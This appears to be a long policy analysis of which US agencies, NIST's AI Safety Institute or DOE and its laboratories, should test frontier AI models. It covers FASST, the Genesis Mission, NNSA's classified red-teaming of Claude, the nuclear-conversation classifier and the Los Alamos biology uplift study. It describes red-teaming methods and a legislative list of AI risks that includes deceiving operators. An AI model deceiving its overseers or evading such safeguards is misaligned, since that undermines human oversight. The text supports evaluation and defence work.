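The first serious objection from Congress was about how NIST planned to spend money. On 2 November, a day after the announcement, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency planned research grants for two outside groups. A spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said there was no apparent competition or public notice for the grants. NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported, citing two unnamed people, that one of the groups was the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND's senior staff had given extensive advice on Biden's order.

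On 14 December six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Besides Lucas, the signatories included the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Obernolte. They asked for a briefing on how NIST would award the grants and insisted on open, scientifically sound research. They spent much of the letter criticizing the field of AI safety, complaining that its findings were "often self-referential" and hadn't improved through criticism from experts, and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions. In a footnote they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) adds that they also wanted to avoid paying for evaluations that don't measure what they are supposed to measure.

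They also warned NIST against hurrying. They wrote that developing good evaluations for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", even before anyone considered how people would use the models.

A NIST spokesperson said that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process", that "no determinations have been made", and that NIST maintained its scientific independence. The spokesperson wouldn't say whether staff had told the committee about RAND. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that the agency had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a news article that AIPressRoom carried. On 19 December NIST publicly asked experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming models, though it isn't clear that the letter prompted this.

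The other early worry was that NIST had too little money. The news article that identified RAND called NIST "notoriously resource-strapped" and said it would almost certainly need outside researchers. In January 2024 four senators, two from each party, asked Senate appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute (Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024)).

The six House members praised NIST's earlier work on AI and wanted it to hold AI safety research to its usual standards, so their criticism was not a case for DOE. Their complaints about the field would have applied wherever the institute went, since no agency had well-validated tests for frontier models in 2023. DOE's one practical advantage would have been that its laboratories already employed thousands of scientists, so it would have depended less on quick grants to think tanks.

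The following summer, McBride (2024) raised a deeper objection to the choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*. McBride argued that NIST owes its success to staying neutral and keeping politics out of measurement, and that it could be drawn into political fights if it evaluated AI systems itself. This has partly happened. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, it announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had never been binding. Despite this dispute over the institute's purpose, the administration kept the centre in NIST with similar duties, as ExecutiveGov reported.

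### If testing became compulsory or classified

If Congress required developers to submit their models, NIST would lose its advantage in asking for voluntary access. Its standing with industry would still help, because testers need a company's engineers to explain how a model works, but tests could go ahead without it.

If testing became compulsory, the case for NIST's measurement expertise would get stronger. A company that had to delay a product because of a failed test would probably challenge the method, perhaps in court, and the government would need to show that the test was sound. Biden's order contained one way to use that expertise without making NIST an enforcer. Under section 4.2, NIST's guidance was to shape the red-team tests that companies reported, while another part of Commerce used the department's Defense Production Act powers to require the reports. If NIST had to run compulsory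 tests itself, McBride's objection would become much more serious, because companies might start to treat NIST's scientists as inspectors in all their other work together.

Classified testing would weaken more of the original reasons for choosing NIST. The 280 organisations in its consortium couldn't help improve test questions they weren't allowed to read, and an international standard has to describe its methods openly. Biden seems to have expected NIST to keep to unclassified work, since he excluded AI components of national security systems from its red-teaming guidelines. Cooperation with Britain might survive, because the US and Britain have exchanged nuclear-weapons information under a treaty since 1958, but most other countries with AI safety institutes have no such arrangement.

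NIST's skill in designing and scoring tests would be just as useful on a classified network. But NIST could provide that skill as an adviser while an agency with cleared specialists ran the tests.

Even some people who wanted to keep the work in Commerce came to think that NIST's centre wasn't enough. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a later proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no existing federal institution has the necessary combination of flexibility, scale and technical depth. It proposes a new research centre that Commerce would sponsor and an outside organisation would run, the same legal form as nearly all of DOE's laboratories.

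## The FASST proposal and its replacement by the Genesis Mission

On 7 May 2024, half a year after the White House announced the AI Safety Institute, DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a much larger AI programme for its own laboratories. Most of the plan was about building AI for scientists, and only a small part was about testing, although FASST is commonly read as a bid by DOE to take over the testing of frontier models.

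### Data, computing, models and applications

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk launched FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington by asking the audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Helena Fu, whose office ran the initiative, told Axios that DOE was less interested in chatbots that recommend holidays than in problems that companies won't or can't invest in. To demonstrate what AI could do, DOE had already worked with Microsoft on a battery material that uses 70 per cent less lithium.

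DOE published its roadmap on 16 July, with a summary in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The plan had four parts, each of which depended on the one before:

- **Data.** The laboratories' particle accelerators, X-ray sources and gene sequencers produce huge amounts of data, but few of them are in a form that a model can learn from. DOE would clean and convert them.
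- **Computing.** DOE would build a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers designed for AI.
- **Models.** On those machines it would train foundation models, which learn a whole field, such as chemistry, before anyone adapts them to a particular job.
- **Applications.** Researchers would then adapt the models to tasks such as finding battery materials, running the electric grid or controlling a fusion reactor.

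Rick Stevens, who heads the computing directorate at Argonne National Laboratory and helped design FASST, presented the most detailed public version of the plan. In late May, he showed a DOE advisory committee slides titled *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, with targets for each year. The table gives the targets for the first and last years.

| Target | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2030 |
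|---|---|---|
| AI hubs in operation | 6 | 12 |
| Foundation models trained or updated | 3 | 12 |
| Applications in use | 10 | 60 |
| AI computing speed, in billions of billions of FLOP per second | 20 | 1,000 |
| Active users at DOE | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Stevens also wanted 1,000 trillion tokens of training data within five years. A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word, and by Stevens's figures GPT-4 and Llama 3 had each been trained on about 15 trillion. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat better than it was, because a tenth of the total was to come from accelerator data, and a model probably learns less from instrument readings than from the same number of tokens of textbooks.

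The computing targets were high enough for DOE to train the kind of models that the government was worried about. Biden's order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Stevens pointed out that a machine performing 10¹⁹ FLOP per second gets close to that in 100 days (10¹⁹ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵). The machines planned for 2026 would have been twice as fast, so they could have passed the threshold in about two months at full speed, or perhaps four to six months at the speeds real training runs reach.

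### Why DOE wanted its own models

Stevens (2023) had made the case for a programme like this in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, given to the Senate energy committee in September 2023. He said that the leading AI groups each had around 1,000 researchers and developers, and that the country would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build comparable systems for science and security. He argued that companies would never train their models deeply on the laboratories' data, that scientists needed models whose training data they knew, and that weapons designers needed models that could run on classified networks.

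By the following spring, Stevens was arguing that the government was investing too little in AI that was neither commercial nor military. Stevens told the advisory committee that companies wouldn't fill the gap because "they can't afford to do it" (AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024)). In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (2024), the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood agreed that industry now led the field and treated the initiative as a chance for the department to adjust to that.

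The argument is strongest for classified work, since no company can train a model on nuclear-weapons data without DOE's permission. It is weaker for open science, where a laboratory could often adapt a commercial model for much less than the cost of training one. Stevens partly accepted this. The 2023 testimony recommends commercial systems wherever they are the best tool, and the 2024 plan was to build applications on openly available models first and switch to DOE's own models as they became good enough.

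DOE published no full cost estimate for FASST. The department asked Congress for $455 million for AI projects in fiscal year 2025, 53 per cent more than it had spent in 2023, according to AIP. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, told Axios that this was a starting point and that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Stevens gave no estimate, but said the programme would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan group of senators had just proposed for all non-defence AI. It would need about 2,000 more staff, roughly 100 for each foundation model. It could also "completely consume" the two largest supercomputers that DOE's Office of Science operates, so DOE would have to build more or turn other researchers away.

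### What DOE proposed on testing

The roadmap announcement contains one sentence on studying AI itself, in which DOE wrote that it would also use FASST to "provide insight into properties of AI systems at scale" and to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. The third part of the plan was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", but Lockwood's notes on DOE's handout summarize it as developing frontier models for science. The handout also listed "AI governance" among the benefits of FASST, and Lockwood thought it was the most compelling one.

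In September 2024 DOE asked the public 16 questions about the initiative in a request for information, on subjects from chip design to training programmes (Department of Energy, 2024). Only question 3(c) was about testing. In it, DOE asked what it should consider when red-teaming models and testing their safety, especially for CBRN risks. DOE described this work as "ongoing", so it didn't need FASST to begin it. In slides from the same month, Fu listed the department's work under the order, including its research on what models can do, separately from FASST.

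Some respondents were more interested in testing than DOE had been. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, answered question 3(c) and a question on releasing scientific models openly. In the summary of its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the group asked DOE to test for technical risks as well as misuse. By technical risks it meant harm that a model causes without anyone intending it, for instance by pursuing a goal its developers didn't want. DOE's question concerned weapons, where the usual worry is a malicious user, so the group's request would have widened the tests considerably. The group also wanted test results to decide which parts of a model DOE released and how carefully it checked users' identities.

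The Center for AI Policy recommended that DOE work with the NIST institute and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to adapt safety tests to the department's needs. It did not ask DOE to replace the institute.

Other groups responded according to their own interests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) offered advice on red-teaming models that could affect biosecurity, and Mozilla (2024) wanted DOE to involve open-source developers in finding threats. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) went furthest, predicting that FASST would let the government "independently validate and monitor AI models" and provide standards for industry to follow, a role close to that of the AI Safety Institute.

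In December, DOE reopened the comment period for its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), citing "overwhelming public interest". The new deadline was 17 February 2025, four weeks after President Biden left office.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

On 10 July 2024 Joe Manchin, the independent senator who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced a bill to turn FASST from a proposal into a permanent programme. Their original text, which appears struck out in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. It also required at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, so DOE would still have had to get the money from the appropriations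 committees every year.

The bill's risk evaluation programme was the nearest thing in FASST to a mandate for testing. The Secretary of Energy would have had to run a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI, within the department's missions and in consultation with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA. The first task was a taxonomy, a structured list of the dangers, which had to include AI's ability to:

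- produce information that would be classified at a given level
- help generate nuclear-weapons information
- help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy
- help write malware that endangers national security
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals
- act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

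The bill went well beyond what Biden had asked of DOE. His order's list of threats for the department left out deception and loss of control, which are not obviously energy or weapons problems. But the bill placed no duty on AI companies, so DOE could not have required a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or answer questions. It also set no number or schedule of tests and didn't mention the AI Safety Institute, although DOE would have had to consult the institute's parent department.

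The bill's drafting was also odd. Under its definition, a foundation model had to be very good, or easily made very good, at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Another clause required DOE to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. Read literally, the bill would have required DOE to build dangerous models, though the senators presumably just borrowed the definition from Biden's order, which used it to describe the models that companies had to report.

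In November the committee replaced the whole text. The new version kept the risk programme and added two items to the taxonomy: a model's vulnerability to hackers seeking its data, and any other emerging risk the Secretary identified. It dropped the $2.4 billion and the minimum sum for each centre. DOE would still have had to set up the programme and at least eight centres, but supporters would have had no specified amount to cite when asking for funds.

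The committee also added a section on foreign visitors to the laboratories. According to the bill's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023. The section would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to set a policy for assessing the riskiest visitors. John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, had complained in September that DOE was not taking Chinese spying seriously. Barrasso's concern also applies to AI testing if a laboratory is to hold the weights of an unreleased model, although most of the foreign visitors would never have access to a classified computer.

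FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, shows that the committee approved the bill on 19 November and sent it to the full Senate two days later without a written report. Such reports usually explain a committee's changes to a bill, so there is no official account of why the money was removed. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Manchin, who hadn't run for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

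A separate DOE bill from September 2024 included work on managing AI's risks and would have authorised $300 million a year, an eighth of Manchin and Murkowski's figure. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

### Was FASST a bid to take over testing?

Manchin's remarks are the best support for the takeover reading. At the 2023 hearing, he argued that the government should build on DOE's existing work "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", according to AIP's *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*. A year later, when the AI Safety Institute already existed, he said his bill would "verify the safety of new large language models", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing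 Research* (2025). Checking every new language model would have given DOE much of the institute's work, but the bill did not require it to do so.

Stevens also wanted DOE to help judge commercial AI. According to the 2024 slides, the government can't regulate AI without expertise that is independent of the industry, and DOE could provide it as a "trusted neutral party". In the 2023 testimony, Stevens had proposed that DOE develop ways to assess the risks of other developers' models, using its supercomputers and AI systems to automate as much of the work as possible.

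Stevens then said that DOE could make these techniques available to regulators, which would not have made DOE the regulator or necessarily the tester. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, given at the same hearing, Turk (2023) said that the country needed better methods for red-teaming AI and that DOE would work on the risks with its "sister departments and agencies". As his main example, he said the laboratories were studying how AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear bomb.

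The dates also weigh against reading FASST as a takeover attempt. Turk told the senators in September 2023 that DOE was already proposing an initiative called FASST, almost two months before the White House announced the institute. DOE could have changed the plan later to compete with the institute, but Stevens's slides contain little evidence of that. None of their yearly targets involves testing a commercial model, and most of the material on AI's dangers is in backup slides at the end. Stevens complained there that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks instead of investing in its advantages.

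The slides overstate DOE's authority in one place. Like DOE's 2023 blog post, they describe the department as leading the work on AI and CBRN weapons, which Biden had assigned to Homeland Security.

DOE was working more closely with NIST while it promoted FASST. In 2024, DOE and the Department of Commerce, which houses NIST, signed an agreement on AI testing. In the same week that Manchin's committee approved his bill, the AI Safety Institute launched the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members included Los Alamos, Idaho and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. DOE announced that the members would develop evaluations and carry out red-teaming together. DOE probably would not have joined if it was trying to replace the institute.

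DOE therefore seems to have wanted a large programme of its own and a supporting role in testing. FASST could still have expanded that role over time. With 2,000 more AI staff, new computers and a risk programme established by law, DOE would have had far more people and equipment for testing than the institute. A later Congress could then have given it the lead at little extra cost.

### What the Genesis Mission kept

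FASST never received its own budget and ended as an initiative with the Biden administration, but some of the work continued. In July 2025 Trump's tax and spending law, Public Law 119-21, gave DOE $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and start building models with it. DOE awarded $87 million for AI projects that year, including ones to prepare accelerator data and to run laboratories with less human help. According to DOE's list of awards, Stevens led part of one project, an automated platform for designing biological systems. On 13 November, in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), DOE asked for advice on a consortium with companies to organise data from all the laboratories.

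Eleven days later Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. Like Stevens, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order put the Secretary of Energy in charge of building an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect the laboratories' computers, data and experiments. DOE had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The table compares the two programmes.

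| | FASST | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Laboratory data converted for AI training | The same, with access to other agencies' and companies' data |
| Computing | New AI supercomputers at the laboratories | Laboratory supercomputers linked with secure commercial clouds |
| Models | Foundation models for science and national security | Foundation models for scientific fields, and AI agents that plan and run research |
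| Applications | Energy, science and security, with an emphasis on clean energy | At least 20 national challenges, including nuclear power, critical materials and microchips |
| Risks from AI | A sentence in the roadmap announcement, one question to the public and a programme in the Senate bill | Security rules for the platform and its users |

Lockwood describes FASST as having "been replaced by Genesis", which is fair, since all four parts of FASST survived in some form. The biggest additions were AI agents and robotic laboratories, where a model could propose an experiment, have machines carry it out and use the result to choose the next one. Genesis also depends more on industry than FASST did. In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This made it a partner of companies whose models its laboratories might have to evaluate.

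The order does not include testing those companies' models for dangerous abilities. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires an annual report to the president on the Mission itself, including the platform's progress and its scientific results. The security provisions protect the platform from spies and hackers. They would matter if DOE later used the platform for classified tests, but they don't require any.

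DOE published its list of 26 challenges in February 2026. They include building nuclear reactors faster, expanding the grid and using AI to discover algorithms for quantum computers. The list doesn't appear to include testing frontier models or any other work on the dangers of commercial AI. DOE treats AI as the means of solving each challenge.

The Genesis order probably omitted frontier-model testing because the White House had already assigned it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan put the NIST centre, by then called CAISI, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, with help from agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking.

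DOE has continued testing outside the Mission. The web address where it once explained FASST now leads to its page on "super intelligence". That page lists DOE's adversarial tests and its assessments of models' scientific abilities under a heading on responsible use, separate from its plan for a single platform for scientific discovery. A laboratory team that wants to test a commercial model for dangerous abilities therefore has little claim to Genesis money and will usually have to get funding from NNSA or another agency.

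## What the national laboratories have tested

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024, a month before DOE launched FASST. Since then, Los Alamos has tested whether ChatGPT helps beginners with laboratory work, and Livermore has built two platforms for testing the AI that energy companies use. DOE's claim as an alternative to NIST is strongest for the nuclear tests, but almost all of their findings are secret.

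### How DOE and NIST divided the work

DOE and the Department of Commerce agreed in the summer of 2024 on who would run which tests. Under its *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST, DOE leads both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. NIST leads unclassified tests for most other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. DOE can also test for chemical and biological threats at any classification level, so both agencies could test the same model on pathogens.

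NIST negotiates with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so a developer does not have to bargain with two parts of the government. DOE therefore gets new models through NIST unless it makes its own arrangements, which the memorandum allows.

Under the memorandum, the two departments can exchange test plans, red-teaming techniques and results. DOE promised its "best effort" to meet NIST's requests for time on supercomputers and cloud testbeds, and it can brief NIST staff who have the clearance and a need to know on classified findings. Before the departments share a company's confidential information, their lawyers have to agree how to protect it. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and neither department pays the other. It lasts five years, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

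A DOE under secretary signed the memorandum in July, and NIST's director signed it in August. NNSA's administrator also had to sign, which may be why Fu told senators in September that DOE was still working on it.

In the National Security Memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered agencies to follow much of this division. He put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release, except for nuclear risk, which he assigned to DOE. The table combines the two memoranda.

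| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, mainly through NNSA | DOE, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute leads; DOE also runs tests | No permanent lead; a DOE pilot project, with advice from Homeland Security |
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Autonomy and loss of control | AI Safety Institute | Not assigned |

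Biden wanted NNSA's nuclear tests to be fast and repeatable. The agency had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to work towards a system with automated questions, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models securely into its facilities. It was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version its staff had fine-tuned to perform better. Testing a fine-tuned version matters because someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it too.

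DOE also had to report to the president every year on what it had found, what needed fixing and whether its methods were good enough. None of these reports appears to be public. Within 30 days of finishing any test, agencies had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute would then tell the developer about serious dangers.

Biden was more cautious about classified tests for chemical and biological weapons. He asked DOE, Homeland Security and the institute to plan them together, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and other countries might reasonably be suspicious if an American nuclear-weapons laboratory asked an AI model to help design a pathogen, even as a test. DOE's supporters seldom mention this disadvantage. The Department of Energy's *DOE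 and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the department's job as coordinating the government's assessments of these threats, a larger role than Biden gave it.

DOE joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute's TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 with ten of its 17 laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The other members came from the Department of Defense, the NSA, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, although most of the scientific institutions named were DOE laboratories.

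### NNSA's red-teaming of Claude

NNSA started working with Anthropic before either memorandum existed. Its specialists first tested whether someone could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet to help develop a nuclear weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which would have let them ask classified questions and compare the answers with what they knew. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

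Both models seem to have been on sale already when NNSA tested them. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so the tests could help it improve its safeguards but came too late to affect the releases. Claude 3 Sonnet also wasn't Anthropic's most capable model at the time, since the larger Claude 3 Opus came out the same day. Testing the two models took ten months, far longer than the 30 days that Biden later asked for, though a pilot is bound to be slow.

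Anthropic didn't disclose what NNSA found, because the subject is sensitive. Some basic facts about the method are also missing, such as how many people took part, how many questions they asked, and whether they used a version of Claude that didn't refuse. It would be especially useful to know what NNSA compared the model with. A correct answer about reactor physics is not very worrying if the same material is in a university textbook, but it is much more worrying if the model has combined scattered public facts into something the government still treats as secret. Telling these cases apart requires a clearance, which is the best argument for having NNSA do this work.

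### The classifier for nuclear conversations

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier to spot dangerous conversations. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, explains how they made it.

NNSA used what its red-teamers had learned to list signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic built a classifier from the list. NNSA couldn't share classified examples for a test, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to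 detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and they repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures measure how well Anthropic can detect harmful prompts, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, which remains secret.

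Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the three figures imply only about 80 in a set of 300. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones. About 73 per cent of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45 per cent of the time (0.99⁸⁰). In practice, that error rate could make most flags false alarms, because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag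 in ten would be correct.

The detection rate may also be too high, since Anthropic refined the classifier after seeing NNSA's feedback and doesn't say whether it held out prompts for the final test.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, where it did raise false alarms, flagging some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic then added a second step, in which another system summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that the conversations about the news were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers weren't writing prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real use, and it would be hard to count the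 dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

Even so, the project solved a problem that could easily have made classified testing useless to a developer. NNSA couldn't tell Anthropic everything it knew, but it still gave the company something its engineers could build into a product. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

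The project may also be weak evidence about the secret findings. NNSA presumably thought that some conversations with Claude were worth detecting, though it might have wanted the classifier as a precaution against later models even if the ones it had tested were harmless.

### Nuclear testing since the pilot

NNSA seems to have made this work permanent. Its Nuclear Threat Science programme, which studies terrorist bombs and stolen or lost foreign weapons, also leads the agency's work on how AI changes the threat. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Department of Energy asked for money to maintain a "repeatable framework" for assessing how AI could help an adversary's nuclear programme.

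The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the department plans to keep experts who can evaluate the nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of both open and proprietary frontier models. Biden used the same phrase in October 2024 to describe NNSA's task, so the agency is apparently still carrying out at least part of his instruction under President Trump.

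DOE wanted to raise the programme's budget from $148.0 million to $200.1 million in fiscal year 2027. Most of the programme is about nuclear devices and materials, and DOE doesn't give a separate figure for AI, so these totals are a poor guide to spending on AI testing. DOE also wanted to study how AI tools could weaken the rules that keep nuclear information secret, for example by helping an adversary make better use of openly available computer codes.

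The partnership with Anthropic became less certain in 2026. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The White House later led a reconciliation with the company before a new clash in June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

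It isn't clear whether NNSA's nuclear-risk tests continued during the dispute over military contracts. Testing a model for danger differs from using it for office work, but an order to stop using a company's technology could easily cover both. NNSA's access depended on the company's consent and on the president's willingness to let agencies deal with the company, so the dispute could have ended the tests.

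NNSA's results may also appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, summarises the tests under the company's safety policy. They cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They don't cover nuclear weapons. NNSA may still have tested the model, since a company's safety policy doesn't determine what the government does.

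NNSA has also been improving the computers on which it could run such tests. In June 2026 it announced its first cloud system with agency-wide authorisation to process Restricted Data up to the secret level (NNSA, 2026). A commercial model on such a system could work with real weapons information. But the first users will be projects under the Genesis Mission, and NNSA didn't mention testing whether models are dangerous.

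### Los Alamos and the beginners

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a very different test in July 2024, which would measure uplift at a laboratory bench. OpenAI's earlier tests for biological threats had relied on written answers, but a person can describe a technique correctly and still be unable to perform it, as OpenAI (2024) pointed out. They planned to have experts and novices use GPT-4o, which could talk and see through a camera, while doing safe tasks, such as putting foreign genes into cells or keeping cells alive, that require some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

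*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a smaller study than the announcement suggested. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and no experts. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

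The researchers dropped the camera and the voice after early trials because volunteers found them distracting and mostly read the text instead. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. This stopped with o1, but participants complained that its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed the work down.

Each participant had about three days to put a gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce the protein, and prepare a sample. The researchers then checked the sample with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

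| Result | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The group with ChatGPT did better on all three measures, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT had made no difference and seven of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least four of those seven in the ChatGPT group half the time. The gap looks larger for the first attempt, but chance alone would still produce a result at least this favourable to ChatGPT about 26 per cent of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and said it was too small for statistically significant results.

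The study had other problems besides its size. Most of the people without ChatGPT eventually completed the task, so there was little room for a model to help. When participants got stuck, a specialist gave them some guidance, which a malicious beginner working alone wouldn't have. This may have raised the success rate in both groups and hidden some of the model's effect. The participants also worked at a leading US scientific laboratory, so they were probably better than most people at following technical instructions.

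Los Alamos National Laboratory had described the work more confidently five months earlier. Its announcement, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments, whereas the paper claims only that its results are consistent with uplift. The announcement also said that the participants learned to make and purify insulin, but they made proinsulin and didn't purify it.

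Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that people differ too much, and success is too hard to measure, for ordinary significance tests to make sense in such studies. They recommended that researchers instead record where beginners go wrong and how the model changes what they do. As a rule of thumb, if a determined attacker has only a 1 per cent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggested testing at least 100 people with the model to catch uplift that occurs about 1 per cent of the time. Even a study with 100 people would miss such an event more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent).

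The Los Alamos researchers are right that watching people is worthwhile. The imaginary red button suggests that the model is weak at giving instructions for particular equipment, and that this is perhaps a good place for a developer to put a safeguard. But the researchers gave up on significance tests too quickly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, found no significant difference between its two groups in how many people completed a core set of tasks. People who used the models more didn't do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These results apply to the models of mid-2025, and later ones may help more, but the trial was large enough to cast doubt on the encouraging pattern among Los Alamos's ten participants.

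The Los Alamos researchers also doubted that anyone could run this kind of test on every new model, because planning, ethical review and the experiments themselves take weeks to months. OpenAI had released o1 about a year before the paper came out. The researchers proposed running a few large studies, perhaps through a consortium, and using the results to design quicker, automated tests for each new model.

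The experiment needed very little that only DOE has, and a university could have done it. The bacteria and equipment were standard, the questions weren't secret, and the money came from the laboratory's internal research fund. Los Alamos would have had a clearer advantage if the task had come from a classified assessment of how a real attacker might work, but then much of the paper would probably have been secret too.

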